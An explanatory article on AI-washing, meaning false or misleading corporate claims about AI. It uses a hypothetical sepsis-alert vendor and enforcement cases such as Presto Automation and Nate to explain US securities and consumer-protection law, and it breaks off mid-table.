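# AI-washing enforcement and the evidence behind corporate AI deployment

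## Who makes claims about AI, and who relies on them

AI-washing means misstating to investors, customers or the public what a company's AI is, does or achieves. A company may advertise AI it does not have, or overstate how well its AI works. In the United States, regulators and prosecutors pursue such statements under general laws against securities fraud and deceptive trade. AI-washing also matters for safety, because hospitals and other organizations buy AI systems partly because of sellers' claims.

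### Origin of the term

The term "AI-washing" copies "greenwashing," a term from the 1980s for false or misleading claims about a company's environmental record. Gartner (2017), a research firm that advises businesses on technology, made the comparison in a July 2017 press release, complaining that many technology vendors applied the AI label too freely. It counted more than 1,000 vendors that called themselves AI vendors or said their products used AI. Some accounts date the term to 2019, two years after Gartner's release, and credit the AI Now Institute, a research institute at New York University.

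In November 2019, Axios' *The dangers of "AI washing"* described products that ran on simple statistics or hidden human labor, such as those of Engineer.ai, a start-up that had raised nearly $30 million to automate app design while human developers overseas secretly made the apps. Brandon Purcell, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Axios that start-up heads are tempted to AI-wash because they know it will bring funding. Svetlana Sicular of Gartner said that chief executives demand that their companies "use AI" whether or not they need it. A company that follows such an order may describe its AI accurately but have no good reason to use it.

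AI-washing most resembles greenwashing in how hard it is for outsiders to check the claims. Elsayed (2026) argues in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* that both practices exploit the gap between what a company knows and what outsiders know. A shopper cannot measure a factory's emissions, and a hospital that buys software cannot easily see how the seller tested it.

### An imaginary hospital

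Suppose a company sells hospitals software that warns the ward when a patient's blood tests, pulse and temperature resemble the start of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. The company is a vendor, meaning it sells or licenses an AI system to others. It is also an issuer, a company that sells securities (here, shares) and so owes investors truthful statements. The hospital is a deployer, meaning it uses the system in its own work.

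The vendor makes its first claim in a sales meeting, where its sales manager tells the hospital's purchasing committee that the software catches 85 percent of sepsis cases, hours before the staff would notice them. The committee cannot check the figure in the meeting but relies on it when signing the contract.

The hospital now makes its own claims. At a training session, the chief nurse tells the ward staff that the software catches most cases early and that an alert means "see this patient now." A night nurse with a full ward relies on both claims, seeing the patients with alerts first and leaving the others until later. The hospital also announces on its website that AI watches over every bed, and a few people may choose the hospital for that reason. Most patients never hear about the software, but they rely on the nurse, who relies on the hospital, which relies on the vendor.

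If the true detection rate is 60 percent, 40 of every 100 patients with sepsis get no alert, instead of the 15 the hospital expected. The extra 25 patients wait longer for treatment, even though the chief nurse and the night nurse both acted honestly.

The vendor also makes claims to investors. It states in its annual report that 200 hospitals use its software and that the software detects sepsis without human review. A pension fund manager reads this, expects sales to grow without much extra spending on staff, and buys shares. If the vendor pays contract nurses to check every alert before it goes out, the business costs more to run than the fund manager believed, and the shares may be worth less. The extra checking might make patients safer. A statement can therefore mislead an investor without harming a patient, and the reverse is also possible.

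A deployer can also be an issuer. If the hospital belongs to a publicly traded chain, the chain owes its investors the truth about how the alert software has affected its costs and patients.

### The documents that carry the claims

The annual report that matters most here is Form 10-K, which most US public companies must file each year with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. It is separate from the annual report that a company sends its shareholders before a meeting, which is sometimes a glossy brochure, although some companies use the same text for both.

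The company writes its own 10-K. According to the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, the law prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements in it, or omitting material information that readers need to avoid being misled. Information is material if it is important enough that a reasonable investor would weigh it in making a decision. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that the report is accurate. The SEC decides which topics a company must cover, and its staff review filings and may send comments, but the agency does not vouch for what the company says.

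An independent accountant audits the financial statements in the 10-K. The imaginary vendor would describe its software elsewhere in the report, either under "Business," where a company sets out its main products, or in management's discussion of the year's results. An investor who reads there that the software works without human review is relying on the vendor's executives, because the auditor has not tested the software.

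A company files a registration statement when it registers securities for sale, commonly on Form S-1. The first part is the prospectus, which the company must deliver to everyone who is offered or buys the securities. The second part contains further information that the company must file with the SEC but need not deliver to investors. According to the SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* (2024), the company must also provide any information beyond the listed items that is necessary to keep its disclosures from being misleading. For example, if the alert vendor truthfully reports an 85 percent detection rate from a trial that left out the patients whose sepsis is hardest to spot, it may also have to disclose that those patients were left out.

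### The agencies that can act

The SEC can bring civil charges against companies and individuals and seek monetary penalties, the surrender of ill-gotten gains, injunctions and bans on serving as a company director, but it cannot jail anyone, according to its *Investor Bulletin* on investigations. The Justice Department can seek criminal indictments for securities law violations, on its own initiative or after a referral from the SEC, according to the handbook *How to Defend SEC Enforcement Actions*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, can order a company to stop a deceptive or unfair practice, or ask a court to do so. In some circumstances, it can also obtain civil penalties and money for consumers. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue under that state's consumer protection law.

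The SEC can seek a penalty for a first violation, but the FTC (2025) says that for ordinary deception it first obtains an order against the company, and civil penalties follow if the company breaks that order. Penalties can come sooner if the company knowingly broke a specific FTC rule or knowingly engaged in a practice the agency had already condemned in a contested case against someone else.

Cases about AI claims make up a small share of the SEC's enforcement work. The SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 and obtained orders for $1.095 billion. However, Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reported that the agency's enforcement chief has staff looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly.

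### What a settled order establishes

Many SEC cases never reach trial. In a settled order, the company agrees to terms such as a penalty and a promise not to repeat the conduct, and the SEC issues the order without proving its allegations. If the SEC has sued in federal court, the court enters the settlement as a consent judgment.

Companies typically settle with the SEC "without admitting or denying" its allegations. From 1972 until May 2026, the SEC refused to settle a case involving a sanction unless the defendant also promised not to deny the allegations in public. In *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026), the agency said it knew of no case it had tried to reopen over a broken promise, and announced that it would not enforce promises already made. As far as the SEC is concerned, a company that settled an AI-washing case in 2024 is therefore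 now free to say that the agency got the facts wrong. The SEC can still settle with companies that admit nothing.

When the SEC settles a case, it gives up the chance to have a court find the facts. A settled order is good evidence of what the agency believed after an investigation in which it could require documents and testimony, but it is weaker evidence of what happened, and no judge has decided whether the conduct broke the law. FTC settlements have the same limit, since a company can sign a consent agreement without admitting liability.

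A 2024 Texas case closely resembles that of the imaginary hospital. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarized patients' records. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that an AI model generates. The Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. Healthcare Dive reported that at least four major Texas hospitals were using the company's products.

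Texas relied on its general consumer protection law. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) notes that many other states have similar laws. Pieces paid nothing, but it agreed to disclose the accuracy of its products truthfully and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. The company denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. Because the case settled, no court decided whether that rate was accurate.

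### Three separate failures

At least three things can go wrong in the imaginary hospital, and each can happen without the other two. Lawyers and journalists often treat a bad claim and a bad product as the same problem in cases like this one.

The vendor can make a false claim even when it has real evidence. Suppose it ran a careful trial in three hospitals, measured a detection rate of 85 percent, and told investors that its software catches 85 percent of cases wherever hospitals use it. If those three hospitals happened to keep unusually complete records, and the rate across all customers is 60 percent, the claim is false. The hospital's use of the software may still be sound. The hospital might have run the software for three months with the alerts hidden from the nurses, compared the results with what happened to its patients, found a rate of 60 percent, and told the nurses to keep up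 their usual rounds. Many false claims are less innocent. A vendor that writes "without human review" while paying nurses to review every alert knows the claim is false, and that knowledge matters a great deal to whether securities law punishes the statement.

US advertising law requires a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it, so a vendor can break this rule even if its claim turns out to be true. Suppose a software vendor's sales team needs a number for a brochure, and an engineer guesses 85 percent without anyone measuring it. A hospital then tests the software on its own patients before relying on it and finds that the guess was right. No patient was harmed, but the vendor still broke the rule because it had no evidence when it published the figure.

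The third failure is deployment without evidence, which can happen even when no one makes a false or unsupported claim. For example, a vendor accurately reports, based on a good study, that its software caught 85 percent of cases in five large teaching hospitals. A small rural hospital buys the software and switches it on without checking whether it works there. At night, the hospital's laboratory enters blood results several hours late, so the alerts arrive after the nurses have already noticed that the patient is ill, or too late to help much. The vendor never claimed that the software would work in rural hospitals, and the hospital made no claims about it at all.

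Laws against deception are hard to apply to the rural hospital because they require a misleading statement or omission. The FTC can act against unfair practices without a false statement, but it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC Act also defines a corporation as one that carries on business for profit, so the agency may lack authority over a charitable hospital. A patient might sue for malpractice, but only after being injured.

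### Why strong AI does not answer the question

In late 2026, the strongest AI systems can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. A company that advertises impressive AI may therefore be describing it accurately.

The alert software offered to the hospital may be an old statistical formula with a new label rather than one of those systems. Even if it contains an excellent model, it can work only from the records it receives, and the nurses may stop responding after a week of false alarms. A system's capability under test conditions is only part of its fitness for use, which also depends on the task, the setting, the patients and the staff. The purchasing committee may find the vendor's figure easier to believe because it has been reading about real achievements in AI.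 To find out whether the alerts would help on its own wards, the hospital has to try the software on its own patients' records and then watch what the nurses do with the results.

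## What counts as AI-washing

A misstatement about a company's AI counts as AI-washing whether it is a number in a brochure, a sentence in a 10-K or a staged demonstration. A half-truth that misleads by omission also counts. The company need not intend to deceive anyone. If an engineer at a vendor of hospital alert software misreads a spreadsheet, and the vendor publishes a detection rate of 85 percent instead of 60, a hospital relying on that figure is misled just as it would be if the vendor had invented it.

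Others define AI-washing differently. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, applied the term to firms that say they use an AI model when they do not, in the announcement of the agency's first AI cases (SEC, 2024). That would exclude a company that uses AI but exaggerates how accurate it is. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, count understatement as well as overstatement, but only when the company intends to promote its products or avoid scrutiny. Including understatement makes sense, since a company can also mislead people by hiding its AI. Requiring intent is less helpful to a buyer, who could not call a false claim AI-washing until someone had investigated the seller's motives.

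### The subjects of false claims

AI-washing can misrepresent at least six different facts about a system. The examples in this table again use the imaginary sepsis-alert vendor and the hospital that bought its software.

| Subject of the claim | What the company says | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "Our AI predicts sepsis." | The software adds up points from a fixed checklist. |
| Ownership | "We built the model ourselves." | The vendor licenses the model from another company. |
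| Human work | "The software works without human review." | Contract nurses check every alert. |
| Performance | "It catches 85 percent of cases." | It catches 60 percent. |
| Timing | "It reads doctors' notes." | The engineers hope to add that next year. |
| Denial of use | "Our nurses alone decide whom to see first." | The software ranks the patients. |

A claim about who owns the model matters to investors, because the owner could raise the price or end the license, but patients have little reason to care about it. A claim about the detection rate matters to everyone. A contract can disprove a claim of ownership, but disproving a claimed detection rate requires records of what happened to the patients.

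A claim that a product uses AI is hard to judge because people disagree about where ordinary software ends and AI begins. Most engineers would not call a computer-scored checklist AI, but they might use the term for a formula that a computer derived from thousands of patient records. Regulators can avoid this dispute when a company has described its technology in detail. If a vendor says its software learns from each hospital's patients, an investigator only has to check whether it does.

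### Presto Automation

Presto Automation, of San Carlos, California, sold Presto Voice, a product that takes drive-through orders, to fast-food restaurants. Its case involved false claims about the product's ownership, its reliance on human workers and its performance. The main account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), a settled order whose findings the company neither admitted nor denied.

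Until 2022, most of Presto's revenue came from tablets that diners use to pay at the table. The company was preparing to go public by merging with a special purpose acquisition company, a listed shell that raises money and then looks for a business to buy. It wanted investors to see it as a technology company with a large potential market, so it emphasized its voice product and played down the tablets. But it had no voice AI of its own ready to install. Shortly before announcing the merger in November 2021, it licensed technology from a supplier, Hi Auto.

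From then until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on Hi Auto's technology, while Presto's filings referred to "our technology" and "Presto's speech recognition technology." One press release said that Presto had developed the product in partnership with Hi Auto, but the SEC considered this inadequate because it did not tell investors that Hi Auto's AI powered every unit. When the merger closed in September 2022, an accompanying private share sale raised about $55.5 million. Ownership of the technology was still unclear to some professionals in August 2023, when employees of an investment bank who had analyzed one of Presto's filings asked whether the company could continue to serve its largest voice customer if Hi Auto left.

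Presto began installing units with its own technology in September 2022. When a driver spoke an order, the software transcribed it for a worker in a place such as the Philippines or India. The worker typed the order into the restaurant's system, and the software read a confirmation back to the driver. Workers entered every order because Presto had designed this first version to depend on them. Yet in five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. In June 2023, Presto began testing a more advanced version that could complete some orders alone, but workers still entered about 70 percent of orders.

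Presto's product used AI to turn speech into text at noisy drive-throughs. If Presto had advertised only that, it would have had nothing to correct. But it claimed to have automated order-taking when people were doing that work.

In presentations to investors, Presto reported "automated order completion" rates of 95 to 99 percent at its largest voice customer's restaurants. It also used the phrase "non-intervention rate." Presto was counting the orders in which no restaurant employee stepped in. The figures were misleading because most readers would assume that no person was involved in those orders. If a worker in Manila typed the whole order, Presto did not count that as an intervention, so software that could not complete a single order by itself could still score 95 percent.

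Presto's later filings show how much the two ways of counting can differ. In December 2023, the company stated that off-site workers handled 100 percent of orders at most of the locations using its own technology. In the same filing, it reported an average non-intervention rate of 85 percent for that technology and said that only certain restaurants reached 95 percent. The software therefore still relied on people off-site, and restaurant staff had to help with about one order in seven, which a restaurant would want to know when deciding how many employees to schedule.

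Presto also did not disclose that the 95 to 99 percent figures came from the technology of a supplier, Hi Auto, and it had not checked the data Hi Auto gave it. The SEC found that Presto lacked an adequate basis for claiming that these units eliminated human order taking, because it did not know in detail how much human work Hi Auto used. The agency did not call the claim false for these units, although Presto's claim about its own units was false.

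Several Presto executives recognized the problem at the time. In January 2022, one wrote to another that accuracy was not a major concern with humans in the loop, the usual term for people who check, correct or do work that a company attributes to its AI. That October, a senior executive told colleagues not to use the term "automation rate" with customers, because it implied that no one was supervising. In January 2023, another executive objected that Presto was telling investors its accuracy was above 95 percent when "AI is doing NONE of the work." This slightly understated the role of speech recognition but was otherwise close to the facts. The SEC found that other senior executives had voiced similar concerns, and that nobody at Presto was formally responsible for making sure its filings were accurate.

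Presto corrected the record only after it learned that the SEC was investigating. On November 17, 2023, in its first correction to include a number, the company disclosed that over 70 percent of orders required a human agent. Four weeks later, it corrected that disclosure too, explaining that the figure came from the few locations trying the advanced version and that every order at most other locations required a human agent.

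These percentages come from Presto's own filings, so they are better established than most findings in a settled order. Whether the earlier wording misled investors is more a matter of judgment, but the SEC had evidence that it did. An analyst who covered the stock had thought the reported rates meant no human involvement, and learned otherwise only from the November filing.

Presto paid no penalty. In announcing the settlement, the SEC (2025) attributed this to the company's cooperation and remedial efforts. In the order, the agency also said it had considered Presto's financial condition. Nasdaq had suspended trading in the company's shares five months earlier. The SEC charged Presto under provisions that do not require intent to deceive, and the order obliges the company only to stop violating them.

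### Nate

Nate, a New York start-up, offered a shopping app that it said could complete a purchase on any retail website after a single tap. Its founder and chief executive, Albert Saniger, faces civil and criminal charges of defrauding investors. He has pleaded not guilty, and the following account of the app and his conduct is based on the government's allegations.

According to the SEC's (2025) federal court complaint, Saniger raised over $42 million by telling investors that AI completed the purchases. In February 2020, an employee of a venture capital fund asked how often a human had to intervene. Saniger replied that "success" ranged from 93 to 97 percent, and exceeded 99 percent on the websites that Nate's target customers used most. The fund invested $4 million five weeks later. At the time, workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were placing virtually all the orders by hand.

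The wording of that reply could matter at a trial. Saniger said that the range applied "if you look at the automation piece only" and if Nate's users fairly represented the world. A defense lawyer might argue that he was estimating what the technology could do under those assumptions. But the fund's employee had asked about the failure rate "today." The SEC says the answer implied that most purchases needed no human, and it is hard to see how else the employee could have understood it.

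In June 2021, an employee told Saniger in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero." That month Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the investors.

In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, which announced the criminal charges, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the actual automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center made the purchases. Saniger allegedly told employees to keep the rate secret, restricted access to the internal dashboard that displayed it, and justified the restriction by calling the data a trade secret.

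The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure that test purchases went through, and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those investors' orders promptly. If so, investors who tried the product could not reliably judge it from their own tests. A demonstration like this can deceive someone even if nobody says anything false. Hospitals face a similar risk if a vendor's staff know which hospitals are still deciding whether to buy, since they can give those hospitals' cases extra attention.

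In the fall of 2021, as the holiday shopping season approached, Nate began to automate some purchases with bots. Such bots follow a script written for one website and fail when the site changes. Saniger had contrasted Nate's technology with these "dumb bots" when talking to investors. If the allegations are true, Nate had some real automation by then but still lacked the AI that Saniger had described. Prosecutors acknowledge that he had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but they allege that it could never complete purchases consistently. That would make Nate a case of presenting a planned product as a finished one.

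In June 2022, a news article cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. The company failed to raise more money, dissolved in January 2023 and returned nothing to shareholders.

The SEC's civil suit and the criminal case against Saniger cover much the same conduct. The SEC is asking the court to order penalties and the return of gains, and to bar him from serving as an officer or director (SEC, *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger*, 2025). The indictment charges him with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

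Both cases have moved slowly. *The First Real Test* (2026), a June alert from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that defends companies in such matters, reported that the SEC first had to serve Saniger with the lawsuit in Spain. In the criminal case, pretrial motions were due in September 2026, and the court had set a status conference for November 5. The firm called this the first AI-disclosure case to head toward trial instead of a settlement. A verdict would show whether a jury finds that claims like these amount to fraud, which the Presto order cannot show.

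Presto and Nate both claimed automation rates above 90 percent while people did nearly all the work, yet Presto paid nothing and Nate's founder, Saniger, could go to prison. The main difference is what the government says each knew and hid. Presto's executives argued internally about terminology and left misleading terms in place. Saniger allegedly hid the true rate even from most Nate employees.

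### Simpler cases

Delphia, a Toronto investment adviser, is the clearest example of a company claiming to use AI that it did not have. From 2019 to 2023, it told clients and the public that it used their collective data to make its AI smarter, so it could predict which companies were about to succeed. The SEC found that Delphia lacked the AI and machine learning capabilities it claimed. The agency could reach this finding without a general definition of AI because Delphia had described a specific process that it was not running. The firm settled for $225,000.

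Global Predictions, of San Francisco, settled on the same day for $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the SEC's findings. Global Predictions had advertised itself as the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and promised expert forecasts driven by AI. The quoted phrase is mainly a claim about status. It suggests that a regulator had looked at the firm's AI and that the firm was the first to have this done, and a customer might rely on that without asking what the AI did. The SEC found the phrase false, but its announcement did not explain how the platform produced its forecasts, so the public learned less about the firm's technology than about Presto's.

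Kubient, an advertising technology company, made false claims about performance. Advertisers pay based on how many people see an ad, and some fraudsters use software to create fake views. Kubient sold KAI, an AI product that was supposed to detect them. According to Quinn Emanuel's summary of the SEC's complaint, Kubient's IPO documents claimed that KAI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300 percent more fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that the company had analyzed no actual data. The specific figure made the claim look like a test result, and few investors could have repeated the test to check it.

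Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty to criminal charges and received a sentence of a year and a day. A guilty plea is stronger evidence than a settlement without admissions. But the Justice Department described the case as an accounting fraud, so the plea does not necessarily confirm everything the SEC alleged about KAI.

### AI as bait

In 2024, the SEC sued the founder of Joonko, an AI hiring start-up, and described the case as "old school fraud using new school buzzwords." That description fits many recent cases, but it leaves open whether every fraud that mentions AI is AI-washing.

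In some cases, the false claim about AI was itself the deception. If Nate's AI had completed 93 percent of purchases, as claimed, its investors would have received roughly what they thought they were buying. Delphia's clients would likewise have had no complaint if its AI had worked as advertised. In other cases, investors would have lost their money even if the AI had worked as the seller claimed.

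Cryptoaiml also counts as AI-washing. The SEC sued this supposed cryptocurrency platform in September 2026. Romero (2026), in *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, reported the agency's allegations that the operators posed as professionals from well-known financial firms in WhatsApp groups, advertised AI trading signals with a "98% accuracy rate," and took about $12.5 million from more than 300 people. No trading took place and the money was sent overseas, so customers would have lost it even if the signals had been accurate.

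On the same day, the SEC sued a second platform, TSAI Pro, which offered to rent customers AI bots that would trade for them. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) put its customers' losses at more than $2.5 million, and the SEC alleges that no trading happened there either. In a similar earlier suit, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *SEC Charges Crypto Firms in $14m Investment Scam*, the SEC alleged that investment clubs with names such as AI Wealth Inc. won people's trust with trading tips they attributed to AI, then sent them to fake trading platforms. No court has tested these allegations.

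Sometimes a case has almost no connection to AI beyond the company's name. In April 2026, a federal court in Colorado entered a default judgment, without a trial of the facts, against AI Investment Education Foundation, a purported investment adviser. According to the SEC's *AI Investment Education Foundation Ltd* (2026), the case concerned false statements in a form the firm had filed with the agency.

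In August 2026, a federal jury convicted Brent Kovar on 15 counts of wire fraud, mail fraud and money laundering. Kovar owned Profit Connect, a Las Vegas company that supposedly ran AI software on a supercomputer to mine cryptocurrency. He took $24 million from at least 400 investors after promising fixed returns of 15 to 30 percent a year and a full money-back guarantee, according to the FDIC OIG's *Jury Convicts Las Vegas Business Owner of Cryptocurrency Ponzi Scheme*. He used some of the money to buy a house and some to pay earlier investors, as if it had come from mining.

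At the end of November, a judge sentenced Kovar to 12 years in prison. Focal News' *Las Vegas Man Sentenced to 12 Years* (2026) reported that the judge compared Kovar's claims about technology to those of Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in scandal. The comparison may fit Presto better, because Theranos had a device. The SEC alleged that it could run only a few of the promised tests and that most samples went through modified versions of commercially available machines. Kovar's main lies were about money, including the profits, the reserves and the guarantee, and a working AI system on a real supercomputer would not have made the guarantee good.

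The SEC's suit against Nathan Fuller, a Texas cryptocurrency trader, is harder to classify. According to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Man Ran $12.3 Million AI-Based Crypto Scheme, SEC Says* (2026), the SEC alleges that Fuller promised profits above 100 percent in as little as 21 days from AI trading bots, and that the bots were fake. If the bots had existed and earned those profits, most of the harm would disappear, as in Nate's case. But Fuller also allegedly told investors that federal deposit insurance protected their money, which would have been false however well the bots traded.

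All these schemes meet the literal definition because each involved false claims about AI. They belong in a separate group when the aim is to learn how companies describe real products. Together they involve tens of millions of dollars and hundreds of victims, so including them in a tally of AI-washing overstates enforcement against companies that sell working software. A hospital can learn something from how Presto counted orders, but the main lesson it can take from Cryptoaiml is to check that the seller exists.

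Fraud at an AI company is not AI-washing if the lie is about something other than AI. In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against Joanna Smith-Griffin, the founder of AllHere Education, which developed AI for schools (*CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024). Prosecutors accused her of inflating the company's financial results to obtain millions of dollars. If they are right, investors were misled about AllHere's income, and the accusation would be the same if the company had sold textbooks.

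The GenesisAI case is only partly about AI-washing. The Miami start-up raised more than $5.3 million from more than 4,000 small investors for an online marketplace where customers could buy AI products. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the company projected revenue of up to $250 million by 2024 and claimed to have customers on a waitlist. The SEC alleged that the waitlist did not exist, an allegation unrelated to AI. It also alleged that the projections had no reasonable basis, in part because the marketplace was still in testing until 2022 and was never commercially viable. Investors who did not know this would have thought that the AI business was further along than it was. The SEC accused the company and its founder only of negligence, and they settled in August 2026 without admitting the allegations.

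### Good results from hidden workers

A claim can also be accurate and still mislead. Suppose the alert vendor says, "Hospitals that use our service catch 85 percent of sepsis cases early," and careful records confirm it. The vendor does not mention that its own nurses read every patient's chart and send most of the alerts, or that the software alone would catch 50 percent.

Whether this is AI-washing depends on what the vendor credits with the result. The claim "Our AI catches 85 percent" is false. The vendor can truthfully say "Our service catches 85 percent," but under the heading "AI for safer hospitals" that sentence is misleading, because most readers will credit the software. Presto's rates misled people similarly. Its executives understood what the workers contributed, since one of them wrote in January 2022 that accuracy could reach "95% or more with humans."

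A company can legitimately employ people to support an AI product. Presto eventually told investors that its human agents entered, reviewed and corrected orders to achieve the accuracy it wanted, which is an ordinary reason to employ them. Drive-through customers may also be better off when a worker helps process their orders.

Hidden human work still causes trouble for those who rely on the result. Investors, such as the pension fund manager who bought the alert vendor's shares, misjudge the costs. Customers do not know how the service will handle a sudden rush. Software may keep up, but a fixed number of workers will fall behind. Nate's turn to bots before the holiday season suggests how this can happen. The hospital has the most to lose. If the vendor cuts its night shift of nurses to save money, early detection may fall from 85 percent toward 50 percent while the software, the contract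 and the brochure stay the same. The hospital would not know to check for the drop because it never knew about the nurses.

### Denying the use of AI

Some companies have reason to hide their AI. An insurer may expect customers to resent software deciding how much of a hospital bill to pay. If it says that only people make these decisions when software calculates the amounts, it misstates what its AI does, as Presto did, but by understating the AI's role. The consequences can be serious because a patient who does not know that software made a decision will not think to ask whether the software was wrong.

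Silence is less clearly AI-washing. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla include companies that do not mention their AI, but a hospital that says nothing about its scheduling software has not misled anyone. It would mislead people if it said something they would understand differently if they knew about the software. Proven examples are scarce. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla mention health insurers such as UnitedHealth, which denied using AI in coverage decisions while acquiring companies like naviHealth, known for its predictive AI. They suggest that the denials may have been untrue but do not establish that they were.

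They also ran an experiment to compare how people judge the two kinds of falsehood. A sample of 401 Americans imagined buying health insurance from a fictitious company, PWXL. Half read that the company claimed to use AI in its services, and half that it claimed not to. Participants then imagined becoming ill a few months later and finding that the insurance paid less than expected. Finally, they learned that PWXL had, or had not, used AI to calculate their coverage. Participants in the four resulting groups, each of about 100 people, rated their attitude toward the company from 1 to 7 (most favorable).

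| | PWXL used AI | PWXL did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Said it used AI | 2.49 (honest) | 2.44 (boasting) |
| Said it did not use AI | 2.12 (denial) | 3.39 (honest) |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compared groups that had heard the same claim. Among people told that PWXL used AI, it made almost no difference whether this was true. Among people told that it did not, those who discovered a lie rated the company 1.27 points lower, a large effect. Willingness to renew the policy and feelings of betrayal followed the same pattern. They concluded that denying the use of AI provokes harsher moral judgments, while boasting about it has no effect, and suggested that consumers may have come to expect companies to exaggerate.

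The same numbers support a different conclusion when a dishonest company is compared with an honest one that behaved identically. When PWXL had used AI, denying it lowered the rating by 0.37 points compared with admitting it. When PWXL had not used AI, boasting lowered the rating by 0.95 points compared with telling the truth. Willingness to renew fell by 0.09 points with denial and 0.84 with boasting. On this comparison, boasting seems to hurt a company more than denial does. This comparison also fits a company deciding what to tell its customers, since the company already knows whether it uses AI and can choose only what to say.

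In both comparisons, the people who were told that the insurer did not use AI, and then learned that this was true, stood out from the other three groups, whose ratings were within 0.4 points of one another. The participants may simply have disliked any sign of AI in an insurer that had just paid them less than they expected. All four groups received the low payout, so the experiment cannot show how people react to a false claim about AI when the product has served them well. For example, a drive-through customer who got the right hamburger might not mind learning that a person in Manila had typed the order. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla acknowledge that they tested only one scenario, in an industry where people may be especially wary of AI.

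## When an exaggerated AI claim breaks securities law

A company can exaggerate what its AI does without breaking US securities law. Whether it has broken the law depends on what it said, what its executives knew and who is suing. Three provisions cover most cases about AI.

| Provision | Who can sue | Statements it covers | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, with the SEC's Rule 10b-5 | The SEC and investors | Any made in connection with buying or selling securities | Scienter |
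| Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933 | The SEC | Those that bring in money or property when someone sells securities | Negligence |
| Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 | Investors | Those in a registration statement | None, if the defendant is the issuer |

Scienter means intent to deceive, or recklessness about whether a statement is true. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove a willful violation beyond a reasonable doubt.

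### Testing one sentence

Suppose a vendor of sepsis-alert software states in its annual report, "Our AI cuts errors by 40 percent." The figure comes from a pilot of the software at one hospital, where the number of sepsis cases that nurses recognized late fell from 50 to 30 in every 200. At the vendor's other hospitals, the number fell only from 50 to 45, a cut of 10 percent.

Anyone who sues must show that the vendor's statement was false or misleading. Most readers would assume it describes all the hospitals that use the software, and read that way, it is false. If the vendor had added "in a pilot at one hospital," the statement would be literally true, but it could still be a half-truth. Suppose false alarms at the pilot hospital rose from 100 to 300 over the same period. Most people would count false alarms as errors, and with those included, total errors rose from 150 to 330.

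The vendor could have avoided this problem by publishing no error rate. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. They must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. A hospital chain that switches on untested software and never mentions it therefore gives its investors little basis for a suit. Section 11 is stricter because it also covers the omission of facts that SEC rules required in a registration statement.

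The statement must also be material to investors. If the alert software brings in most of the vendor's revenue, investors would want to know whether it works well enough for hospitals to keep paying for it. If the vendor mainly sells beds and X-ray machines, a judge might decide that no reasonable investor would have cared about the error rate, even though it matters just as much to patients with sepsis.

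The vendor's state of mind is often the hardest element to prove. If the chief executive had read the 10 percent figure before signing the report, she knew the sentence was false. If she knew the other hospitals' results had arrived and chose not to look at them, a court might call that reckless. But if an analyst mislabeled a spreadsheet column and nobody checked it, the vendor was probably only negligent. The SEC could still sue under Section 17(a)(2) if the vendor had used the claim to sell shares. It charged Presto under that provision over its claims about automated drive-through orders.

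Investors suing under Section 10(b) must also set out specific facts in their complaint that support a "strong inference" of scienter, a requirement Congress added in 1995. The Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Judges usually apply the test before investors can demand the company's internal documents, so investors need another source for these facts, such as a former employee or a government report.

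Unlike the SEC, investors must also prove reliance and loss. When shares trade in an active public market, courts generally presume that the price reflects a company's public statements, so the pension fund manager can sue without having read the annual report. An investor in a private start-up has to show that the claim influenced their decision to invest.

To recover a loss, investors must connect it to the false statement. The connection is clear if the vendor's shares fall because a hospital publishes its own 10 percent result. But investors cannot recover a loss caused by a rival's price cut, even if the vendor invented the 40 percent figure.

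### Vaguer and more hopeful versions

The vendor could change the wording in ways that make it much harder to sue.

| What the vendor writes | How courts classify it | What usually decides the case |
|---|---|---|
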